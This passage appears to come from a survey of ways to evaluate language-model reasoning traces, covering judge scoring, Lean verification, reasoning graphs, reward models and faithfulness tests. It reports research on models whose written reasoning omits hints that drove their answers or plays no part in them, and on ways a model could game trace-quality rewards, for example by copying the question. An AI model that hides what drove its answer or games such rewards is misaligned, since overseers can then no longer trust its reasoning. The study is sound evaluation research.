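The last row shows the largest difference. The mathematicians often wrote tersely, and the judge seems to have preferred the models' fuller style, even when the models were wrong. Utility depends less on style because a polished solution scores well only if the solver can use it. The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that scored above average with the judge but below average on utility. About 71% omitted steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning.

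The method works only if the related problems are neither too easy nor too hard. A current model would solve the 75-litre tank problem after reading trace B or no trace at all, so the score would not distinguish A from B. If the related problems are too hard, every candidate scores close to zero. On Daft-Math, a set of easier competition problems, the LLM judge's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for utility.

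The method needs no reference answer for the original question, but someone must supply the related problems and their answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each expert-written set of problems and solutions. They had some success with problems generated by models, but models also supplied the answers and the labels in that test.

Utility can also reward a shortcut. A solution that set *a* = *b* = 1 in the earlier inequality problem, and proved nothing, could still help the solver with similar inequalities and earn a high score. A high score is good evidence that the method transfers, but weak evidence that the argument is complete. Because the score applies to the whole solution, it also does not show where an error lies.

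### Formal proof

Formal proof is the strictest of these checks. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. It comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. A user writes a statement, such as "if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *a* > *c*", and its proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules, the definitions and earlier theorems. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that users can export proofs and check them independently with other programs.

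The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version takes the numbers from ℕ, which in Lean includes zero. That makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. The definitions needed to state an advanced theorem can run to thousands of lines, and a person has to read them to be sure that the formal version matches the intended one.

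In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the main theorem of the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code covered the main result.

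Even when the formal statement is right, the proof may be unrelated to the reasoning in the trace. Suppose a model writes trace B and then a Lean proof that (60 − 20) / 4 = 10. Lean can verify this by calculation, and the answer is correct. But the proof never mentions 50, so trace B is as faulty as before. The prose and the proof can also come from different authors. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the AxiomProver system writes a proof in Lean and human mathematicians then add the explanation.

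In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model had to write a complete Lean proof straight after each trace. It earned the reward for a verified proof only 13.8% of the time on one set of logic problems and 4.4% on another. The proofs that passed typically consisted of one command that told Lean to simplify the statement automatically, and they had little in common with the steps of the trace.

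To check the trace itself, researchers have to translate its steps into formal statements. *Safe* (2025) does this one step at a time. If a model transforms one inequality into another, the first becomes the premise and the second becomes the statement to prove. A language model writes the translation and is allowed to skip steps that need no check or that Lean cannot handle. *HERMES* (2025) also tests the translation. Another call to a language model turns the Lean statement back into prose, and a model then compares this with the original step. Only statements that match go to the prover, the program that searches for a proof. Any proof it finds is certain, but whether the translation matches the step still depends on a language model's judgement.

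Translation is the weakest part of this process. In trace B's ordinary wrong counterpart, the model writes "50 / 4 = 12.5". If a translator treats the numbers as whole numbers, Lean's division drops the remainder, so "50 / 4 = 12" is true. A more serious problem is when the translator changes a false step into a true one, which *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls silent correction.

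Researchers took 12,784 steps from ProcessBench solutions that human annotators had marked as free of errors, and had a language model alter each one to make it invalid. Eight translation systems then translated both versions into Lean. A prover tried to prove each statement and also its negation, because failing to find a proof does not show that a statement is false. If the prover proved the translation of an invalid step, the translator had probably corrected the error.

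In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and drew a false conclusion. A system called Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number, although it had treated *x* as a real number in the valid version of the step. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

The four systems trained specifically for translation all had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them at preserving valid steps, was also the most likely to correct invalid ones on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training the systems to produce provable statements. Correcting a step helps someone who wants a theorem, but it hides the errors that checking a trace is meant to find. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, which had no such training, silently corrected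 fewer steps. The test catches only some bad translations, since a system that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

People who know what they meant can catch some of these mistakes. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean and shows in ordinary language how it interpreted each step, so that students can see whether it checked the argument they intended. Nobody can check the interpretation of a model's trace with equal authority. The tool also warns students about large jumps, because Lean may be able to prove a step that leaves out the reasoning the exercise was meant to teach.

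Much of a thinking model's trace contains nothing for Lean to prove. "Wait" and "let me try another approach" are not mathematical claims, and most clinical reasoning has no agreed formal version. Logic puzzles are easier to check because a program can test claims about them directly. In trace C, Lean would disprove "60 − 20 = 50" and prove the division, but these results would not show that the answer no longer depends on the mistake.

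## Scoring long traces that backtrack and correct themselves

A search for the first error gives the same result for trace C of the tank problem (60 − 20 = 50. Wait, 40. 40 / 4 = 10.) as for trace B, although only B's answer relies on the 50. The first-error rule suits short worked solutions, where each step usually builds on the one before and a mistake makes the later steps wrong too. It suits thinking models less well, because they try several ideas, check them and drop many.

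### What step-by-step scoring misreads

A long trace contains many sentences that make no claim about the problem, such as "Let me try working backwards", which may be a poor plan but can't be false. PRMs score these sentences anyway. *ReasoningFlow*, which maps how the steps of a trace relate to one another, reports that 24–51% of the errors PRMs flagged in its traces were plans or comments. Qwen's PRM also accepts only 4,096 tokens, which is less than the average length of a trace in DeltaBench.

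Deliberately false statements cause a different problem. A model might test a guess by writing, "Suppose 20 litres are left after 12 minutes. By then 48 litres have drained, so only 12 are left. So it can't be 12 minutes." The opening statement is false, but the argument is sound and depends on it. Proof by contradiction works the same way. To judge such a passage, an evaluator has to recognise where the assumption stops applying and check that the contradiction follows from it. When a model splits a problem into cases, the evaluator should also check whether the cases cover every possibility.

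Models take back correct steps as well as wrong ones, so an evaluator who ignores every retracted step will discard some correct reasoning. When models explicitly corrected a step, *ReasoningFlow*'s automated judge rated 64% of the original steps as correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. Corrections therefore tend to help, but the evaluator still has to check the new step.

### Drawing the graph of a trace

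*ReasoningFlow* turns a trace into a graph. The nodes are pieces of text, usually sentences, and labelled edges run from earlier pieces to later ones. Apart from the question itself, there are eight types of node. Reasoning nodes derive something new, planning nodes announce what comes next, and reflection nodes comment on earlier steps. The other five types are outside facts, restatements, assumptions, examples and conclusions. The 14 types of edge fall into four groups:

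| Group | Edge labels | What the edges show |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | How a step comes from earlier premises, plans or facts |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | What prompts a plan, and whether it continues, checks, divides or replaces earlier work |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | What a comment expresses about an earlier step |
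| Validate | support, attack | Whether a later step agrees with an earlier one or contradicts it |

Trace C has three nodes besides the question, and these edges connect them:

| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Question | infer | 60 − 20 = 50 |
| Question | infer | Wait, 40 |
| 60 − 20 = 50 | attack | Wait, 40 |
| Wait, 40 | infer | 40 / 4 = 10 |
| Question | infer | 40 / 4 = 10 |

The only edge leaving the wrong step is an attack, so the step is not a premise of the answer. In trace B, an "infer" edge would run from "60 − 20 = 50" to "50 / 4 = 10", so the answer would depend on the error.

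Four researchers first annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 for nodes and 0.92 for edges (1 is perfect agreement), though all started from the same division into steps. Gemini models then annotated 1,260 more traces, from five models working on AIME problems, GPQA science questions and debating topics, at a cost of about $2,600. The best model's F1 against the hand-made graphs was 0.87 for node types but only 0.65 for edges, which determine whether an error counts as load-bearing.

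### What happens to the errors

A Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was correct, and the researchers followed each wrong step through the graph. Averaged equally across the three thinking models and two tests, 79.6% of wrong steps never connected to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a correct answer, and 14.4% connected to a wrong one. Pooling all the wrong steps instead gives 83%, 6% and 11%.

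| Model and test | Wrong steps | Unused | Fed a right answer | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
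| Qwen2.5-32B (not a thinking model), AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a thinking model), AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The paper states that models without extended reasoning generally leave more errors unused on GPQA than on the AIME, but DeepSeek-V3 did the reverse. Among the thinking models, gpt-oss-120b made the fewest errors on both tests but had the largest share of errors that ended in wrong answers. Counting errors alone would not show how often they led to wrong answers.

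The researchers examined 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 40% of cases the model had switched to another strategy, in 33% it had noticed and corrected the mistake, and in 10% it had rejected an assumption. Another 10% were mistakes in the graph, which lacked an edge for a real connection. The rest were irrelevant facts.

The models' comments on their own steps partly indicate which steps are wrong. Steps with a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones. A negative comment such as "This seems off" is therefore evidence of an error, but a scorer that rejected every step with such a comment would reject many correct ones.

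All of these figures rely on a judge model's labels for which steps are wrong. When the researchers checked 153 of the flagged errors, 61.4% were clearly errors, 19.0% were partly wrong and 19.6% were not errors. The wrongly flagged steps may inflate the 6.0%, because correct steps often lead to right answers. The researchers did not check for errors the judge missed.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 draw new graphs of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The share of errors that went unused hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that contributed to right answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share that contributed to wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused is evidently more reliable than the split between those that contribute to right answers and those that contribute to wrong ones. The thinking models are all open-weight and from 2025 or earlier,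 so current commercial models may behave differently.

If a mistake leads a model to abandon a good method and settle on a bad one, even a correctly drawn graph may count the mistake as unused, although it changed the answer. The edges show how the text presents its argument, and they corresponded poorly to measurements of causal influence between steps.

### How concentrated the deduction is

A program can check the claims in a puzzle trace without a judge. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 kinds of grid puzzle and examines the traces for one, Tents, in detail. The player places a tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch and each row and column holds a given number of tents. If a tree has two free squares beside it and one is in a column whose given number is zero, the tent must go in the other.

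Language models extract such claims from the trace and link each one to the claims it follows from. A program then compares the claims with the puzzle's rules and solution. It skips claims about a partly filled grid because those are hard to track. If the trace explicitly rejects a branch because it leads to a contradiction, the program does not count that branch's assumption as an error.

The resulting graph gives an efficiency score:

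η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C\*|).

|V| is the number of claims in the graph, and |C\*| is the smallest number of claims that states the whole solution. H is an entropy, which measures how widely the argument spreads over the claims. To calculate it, imagine one unit of flow, divided equally among the claims that follow from no earlier claim. Each claim passes its flow on in equal parts to the claims that depend on it. If *p*(*v*) is claim *v*'s share of all the flow that passes through the claims, then

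H = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*).

When the flow is equal everywhere, H equals log |V| and η is 0. When the flow is split equally among only |C\*| claims, η is 1.

The formula also works on the tank traces if we treat the three numbers in the question as claims and "10 minutes" as the whole solution. In trace A, each given number starts with 1/3 of the flow. The 40 receives 2/3 of the flow from the 60 and the 20, and the answer receives the full flow. In trace C, half the flow from the 60 and the 20 goes to the abandoned 50 and stops there.

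| Trace | Claims | η |
|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 5 | 0.07 |
| B: two errors that cancel | 5 | 0.07 |
| C: error repaired | 6 | 0.02 |
| E: sound, by another route | 6 | 0.05 |

A and B tie because the score depends only on the shape of the graph. Trace C, whose argument is sound, scores lower than B. The score needs to appear beside the share of true claims, which Berdoz and colleagues report separately. The most direct trace here scores only 0.07, so η is not a percentage of useful reasoning.

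On real traces, η can differ between solutions that are equally correct. In the slides by Berdoz and colleagues, two correct solutions to the same puzzle by the same Qwen3 model score 0.059 and 0.362. Across 85 solved Tents traces, η had a correlation of 0.33 with the share of claims that were true and 0.55 with the share of the graph that supported the solution. The latter share is close to what the formula is designed to measure. In a smaller comparison, η averaged 0.127 for 35 correct traces and 0.055 for 10 failed ones.

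The program determines with certainty whether each claim is true, but not whether the links between claims are correct. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct and most of the others were missing a premise. They also report that η varied by only 1.9% across six models used to extract the claims. Yet for the same Qwen3 traces, their table lists averages from 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the extractor.

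A model can reason well and still get a low η. One that happens to try the right branch first will score higher than one that tries the wrong branch, refutes it properly and moves on. That difference matters to someone paying for tokens, but it is weak evidence of which model reasons more carefully.

### Profiles of reasoning behaviour

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) classifies each step by the kind of thinking it involves. It uses the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. A Llama model divides the trace into steps and assigns each one a level. Two people labelled 1,633 of the steps, and their labels agreed closely with the model's (Cohen's kappa of about 0.91), but this check did not test how the model had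 divided the text.

The seven models in the study usually began mathematics problems by recalling and interpreting the question, then calculated, and checked their work towards the end. The proportions differed between models, with evaluating making up 25.6% of the steps by one Qwen3 model but only 9.3% of those by a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Across all the models, evaluating fell from 18.8% of steps in the traces to 5.4% in the visible explanations, so a profile of the explanations alone would understate how much checking took place.

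Such a profile does not measure whether the steps are right. "60 − 20 = 40" and "60 − 20 = 50" are both labeled "applying", so traces A and B have the same profile. The labels can also make a fault look like a cognitive style. Phi-4-Reasoning stood out for "remembering", the label given to 28.4% of its steps. When the researchers read some of its traces, they found that the remembering at the end was often the same looping that lowered its Filtered Reasoning Score.

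Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also tested whether the profiles predict correct answers. They trained a simple classifier on 9,132 traces, half of them correct, using the share of each level, the transitions between levels and the token count. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a correct trace above an incorrect one, was 0.676, compared with 0.613 for a classifier that used only the token count. Accuracy was barely higher, at 63.1% compared with 62.3%. Moving from applying to evaluating was associated with correct answers, while switching back and forth between analysing and evaluating was associated with wrong ones. Hard problems may cause both the switching and the mistakes.

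Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, use a much finer scheme of 28 elements drawn from cognitive science. The elements fall into four groups:

- properties that sound reasoning should keep, such as logical coherence;
- controls over the process, such as setting goals and recognising what one doesn't know;
- ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or in a hierarchy;
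- operations, such as checking and backtracking.

Li and colleagues applied the scheme to about 192,000 traces from 18 models working with text, images and audio. The models used nearly every element, so checking which ones appear would hardly distinguish good reasoners from bad. The researchers therefore also recorded the order in which the elements occurred. Models most often began building a solution before working out what the problem involved, whereas successful reasoning began with identifying the problem's important features and constraints.

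Profiles also depend heavily on the task. In *ReasoningFlow*, graphs grouped more by task than by model, and the thinking models' patterns resembled one another more than the ordinary models' did. A model may seem unusually analytical only because it was given more problems that call for analysis.

### A reward for well-organised reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) define good reasoning in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. Their ME² principle covers the efficiency and effectiveness of both the whole structure and each individual step.

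| | Efficiency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole structure** | No needless branches or repeated checks | A coherent argument that stays on the problem |
| **Individual step** | No padding or repetition | Valid and consistent reasoning |

Zhang and colleagues compare two traces for the same problem by having a language model turn each into a graph. The model judges the structure from a summary of every branch, and the individual steps only from the main path to the final answer. An error on an abandoned branch therefore does not count against the steps, but the branch may still make the structure less efficient. They show the traces to the evaluator, DeepSeek-V3.2, in both orders and keep only the preferences that stay the same.

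They used about 103,000 of these comparisons to train the Thinking Reward Model (TRM), which gives each trace a single score *r*. Training fits the scores to the preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that trace *a* is preferred to trace *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*_b − *r*_a)).

The training data was filtered to include only traces with correct final answers, so TRM could not learn to score reasoning by whether the answer was right. But the filter checks only the answer, so it would admit trace B. Whether TRM learns to penalise B's errors depends on DeepSeek detecting them.

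On about 1,500 new comparisons, TRM agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time and Qwen's PRM 46.3%. DeepSeek made those labels too, so the 88.6% measures how well TRM imitates DeepSeek, and people might well prefer different traces. The PRM's low score is not surprising, since it is meant to detect wrong steps and both traces in each comparison had right answers.

Using TRM to choose among several attempts gives better evidence. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.7% with one attempt to 64.0% when TRM chose from 16. TRM had never trained on a wrong answer, so something it learned to reward in reasoning also distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. That may be sound argument, but it may also be brevity, because TRM rewards efficiency and long traces are more often wrong. The published comparison includes two PRMs but no rule that picks the shortest trace. Such a rule would help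 separate these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also used TRM as a reward in training:

reward = *c* × (0.8 + 0.2 × *q*),

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is TRM's score converted to a number between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however elegant the trace, and a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1. This guards against the collapse that occurred when TRACE's structural score was the only reward. Compared with rewarding answers alone, the addition raised the average accuracy of three models by roughly 2 to 4 points. DeepSeek also preferred the reasoning of the TRM-trained models, but it had supplied the preferences behind the reward, so the gain in accuracy is the stronger result.

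### Trace length

The simplest profile of a trace is its length, and several of these studies associate long traces with failure. Token count was the strongest single predictor of a wrong answer in Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' classifier. In the Tents puzzles, token count correlated at −0.58 with the share of true claims, more strongly than η did. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since harder puzzles produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Difficulty probably explains much of it, but the correlation was −0.77 among the 7 × 7 puzzles alone, so grid size can't be the whole explanation. Models may also write more because they have gone wrong and are trying to recover.

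Length had almost no correlation with η (−0.05). In longer traces, a larger share of the claims checked the solution, which may waste effort or catch a mistake, depending on the trace. Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret. Across the full set of puzzles, GPT-5 solved 54.3% with an average of about 12,900 tokens, while Kimi K2 solved 43.8% with about 36,300. For doctors' case reports, by contrast, longer traces covered more of the reference reasons.

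Length can therefore be a warning sign when one model works on similar problems, but it is poor evidence about the quality of a particular trace. Trace C, for example, is longer than trace B because it contains the correction that B needed.

### Resemblance to human reasoning

Researchers often describe traces in psychological terms, which may suggest that a trace is better if it resembles human thinking. Li and colleagues compared the models' traces with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud on the same 30 problems. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on the limits of what they knew. The models' traces stayed highly coherent even when their answers were wrong. A reader who relies on these signs of confusion could therefore easily miss a model's mistake.

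Li and colleagues also tested whether a better structure improves answers by instructing models to follow patterns found in successful traces. For a moral dilemma, this meant identifying the conflicting positions, listing possible resolutions, and then tracing the consequences of each. The strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas, though a dilemma has no answer key, so that gain depends on how the evaluator grades it. Weaker models became less accurate when they followed the same kind of guidance. These results are better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the structure of the reasoning directly. But the patterns came from successful reasoning, so the gains don't show that resembling a person helps.

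## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Scores and graphs describe the text of a trace, so they can't establish whether the text contributed to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose validity and faithfulness as the two main targets for evaluating reasoning, and a trace can have either one without the other. The table shows how four models might have produced two of the tank traces.

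| | The text produced the answer | The text played no part |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid (trace A)** | The model subtracts, reads back the 40 and divides it | The model has memorised the puzzle and writes the steps for show |
| **Invalid (trace B)** | The model makes two slips and reports the result | The model already has 10 and bends the division to reach it |

Written text can also help a model even if its content doesn't matter. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models did well on demanding tasks even though the tokens between question and answer were meaningless filler. The extra tokens gave the models more computation.

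### Editing the trace

The usual test for influence is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too. In an early example, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with filler. Chen and colleagues report that Lanham's team found models relied on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others, and that larger models tended to produce less faithful reasoning.

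An evaluator can try each edit on trace A (60 − 20 = 40. 40 / 4 = 10.). If the model still answers 10 when the trace is cut after the subtraction, it did not need to write out the division. If it still answers 10 when the whole trace is deleted, it may not have needed to write anything.

The results of corrupting a step are harder to interpret. Suppose the evaluator changes the 40 to 50 and lets the model continue. If the model answers 12.5, it used the number it read. If it answers 10, it may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as in trace C. Simply counting how often the answer changes treats such a correction as a sign that the text had no influence.

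### Planting a hint

Another test adds something to the question that should not affect the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models several worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for that answer without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended this kind of test to thinking models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

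For the tank problem, an evaluator might add "A professor believes the answer is 12" and run the question with and without that sentence. If the model answers 10 without the hint and 12 with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The score is the share of such cases in which the trace mentions the hint. The evaluator also needs repeated runs without the hint to see how often the model answers 12 anyway.

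A trace can do well on editing tests and still fail a hint test. A model influenced by the professor's remark might write "60 − 12 = 48. 48 / 4 = 12." Its answer may depend entirely on those two equations, so editing them would change it. But neither equation mentions the remark that led the model to subtract 12. Editing tests miss this omission because they measure only whether the text influences the answer. Hint tests can detect it because they check whether the text leaves out something else that influenced the answer.

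Hint tests cover only the influences that the evaluator thought to plant. The written reasoning could mention every planted hint and still omit that the model used a memorised solution.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the truncation test into a score and used it to study what training on final answers does to reasoning. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace after every token and makes the model answer at once. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its original answer after reading the question and the first *k* tokens of the trace, and let *p*_T be the probability after all *T* tokens. Then

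CIR = (1 / *T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer or anything else. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities of the original answer are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model gives the answer 10 a probability of 0.2 during the first half of trace A and 1 during the second half. JS is then about 0.61 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the CIR is about 0.3. If the model had memorised the puzzle, it would give 10 a probability of 1 throughout, and the same text would have a CIR of 0. Trace B could have a high CIR, because CIR does not measure whether the steps are right.

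The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), concerns what a reader can learn from the trace. A program deletes the model's answer wherever it appears. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then answers the problem twice, once from the remaining text alone and once from the text and the question together:

SR = 1 if the two answers are the same, and 0 if they differ.

Trace A still contains "40 / 4" after its answer is deleted, so the verifier should reach 10 both times. A trace containing only "Find how much water must drain, then divide by the rate" has no numbers, so the verifier can't answer without the question. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is permissive, since a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. Trace B could also pass if the verifier worked out 12.5 both times. Neither measure needs a reference answer.

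The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model, separately on each of 40 tasks, including puzzles, from a collection called ReasoningGym. The reward depended only on the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the trace short hardly affected the answer. The researchers conclude that on such tasks the model's answer is effectively fixed before it starts to write.

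Another experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers retrained the model on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote reasoning was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that did not. On tasks where either score was higher, it was 18 points more accurate.

Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with none of the intermediate grids, which left a reader nothing to check.

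One of two remedies that Yu and colleagues found was to train the model to imitate 64 examples of reasoning by o3-mini, without the final answers, before the usual training. On eight tasks where scores had been near zero, CIR then reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy rose too, probably because the examples also taught the model how to solve the tasks.

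The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. A model could similarly raise CIR by delaying the step that settles the answer.

### When the model reasons again

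A model whose trace has been deleted may still work the problem out in its reply if it can write freely there. The evaluator may then wrongly conclude that the trace was unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect in May 2026 with three open-weight models. They collected each model's traces, removed them, and asked for answers in two ways. In the first, the model could write up to 5,000 tokens. In the second, the researchers started the reply with words such as "Thus, the answer is", so the model had to answer immediately. The table shows accuracy in per cent on AIME 2025, the programming test CodeElo and the science test GPQA.

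| Test and model | Full trace, free reply | No trace, free reply | No trace, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.0 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME, gpt-oss-120b | 91.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| CodeElo, OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.2 | 49.0 | 7.6 |
| CodeElo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| CodeElo, gpt-oss-120b | 49.1 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| GPQA, OLMo-3.1-32B | 57.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |
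| GPQA, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.3 | 67.2 | 47.0 |
| GPQA, gpt-oss-120b | 72.2 | 48.5 | 44.4 |

Results from free replies can be misleading. When OLMo can reply freely on programming problems, deleting the trace seems to lower its accuracy by only 6 points, but its accuracy drops to 7.6% when it has to answer immediately. On AIME, DeepSeek's accuracy without a trace is 46.3% or 0%, depending only on how the researchers asked for the answer. The results for gpt-oss-120b were similar either way. CIR avoids the problem because it uses the probability of an immediate answer.

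On GPQA, all three models scored above the 25% expected from guessing even without any written reasoning. They can evidently produce some of the answers from memory or by quick inference, and a long trace may contribute little on those questions.

Requiring an immediate answer also has a drawback, because it tests whether a model can find an answer in a finished trace, not whether the model needed the steps to write that trace. Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the lines of traces at random caused almost no loss of accuracy on AIME. Hiding every digit in the mathematical traces reduced accuracy to zero, but hiding all the words raised it by 4.7 points. They conclude that models read reasoning more like an unordered set of constraints than like a proof.

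That may be true when the model reads the trace, but the order could still have mattered when the model wrote it. In trace A, the model may need the 40 before it can write the division. Once both lines exist, it can find the 10 whichever comes first. The effect of shuffling also depends on the task. The paper reports a loss of under half a percentage point in all three subjects, but its table shows larger losses in programming, where OLMo fell from 55.9% to 46.3% and gpt-oss-120b from 50.3% to 43.4%.

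### Links between steps, and agreement between measures

Tests can also measure how steps within a trace influence one another. The links in *ReasoningFlow*'s graphs corresponded poorly to the causal influence between steps, as measured with the method from *Thought Anchors* (2025).

Some mismatch is expected. In trace C, the false subtraction probably prompts the model to write "Wait, 40", so it has a causal effect even though no later step uses it as a premise. A model can also recalculate the 40 from the question before writing "40 / 4", even though the earlier line seems to supply it. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the automatically drawn graphs or from the causal measure itself. Either way, an error that the written argument depends on may not have produced the answer.

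Different measures of faithfulness may also give different results. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, tasks with larger gains in accuracy tended to have larger gains in SR (a correlation of 0.57), but the correlation between gains in accuracy and gains in CIR was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. Evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the effects of training depending on which of the two measures they used.

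*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents FaithMATE, a framework for examining how reliable the existing metrics are. The research behind it distinguishes contextual from parametric faithfulness. Contextual tests, such as truncation, change the text the model reads. Parametric tests change the model itself, for example by making it unlearn what a step says and then asking the question again. A model that has memorised the tank problem might ignore an edit to its trace, yet fail after unlearning how to subtract. The contextual test would suggest that the written reasoning did not affect the answer, while the parametric test would suggest that the model had relied on the knowledge in it.

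Some metrics called "faithfulness" do not test what caused the answer at all. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, split a trace at several points and have a language model write a faulty continuation from each one. In one example, the original reasoning correctly finds the hypotenuse of a triangle and then the side the question asks for, while the faulty version confuses the two. A judge model compares the original continuation with the faulty one:

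faithfulness = comparisons in which the judge prefers the original / all comparisons.

The method multiplies this by the judge's confidence that the reasoning leads to the correct answer. The comparison helps counter models' tendency to approve of their own reasoning. But the edits test the judge, and the method doesn't check whether they change the original model's answer. Trace A would beat a version containing "60 − 20 = 50" even if the model that wrote Trace A had memorised the answer. The score is closer to a measure of the reasoning's validity and coherence than of its effect on the answer.

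### Usefulness to a weaker model

A trace may be useful to someone who wants to check or learn from it, even if it did not drive the answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much a trace helps a weaker model. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, progressively longer openings of a stronger model's trace and had them continue from each one. They used only problems that the stronger models had solved.

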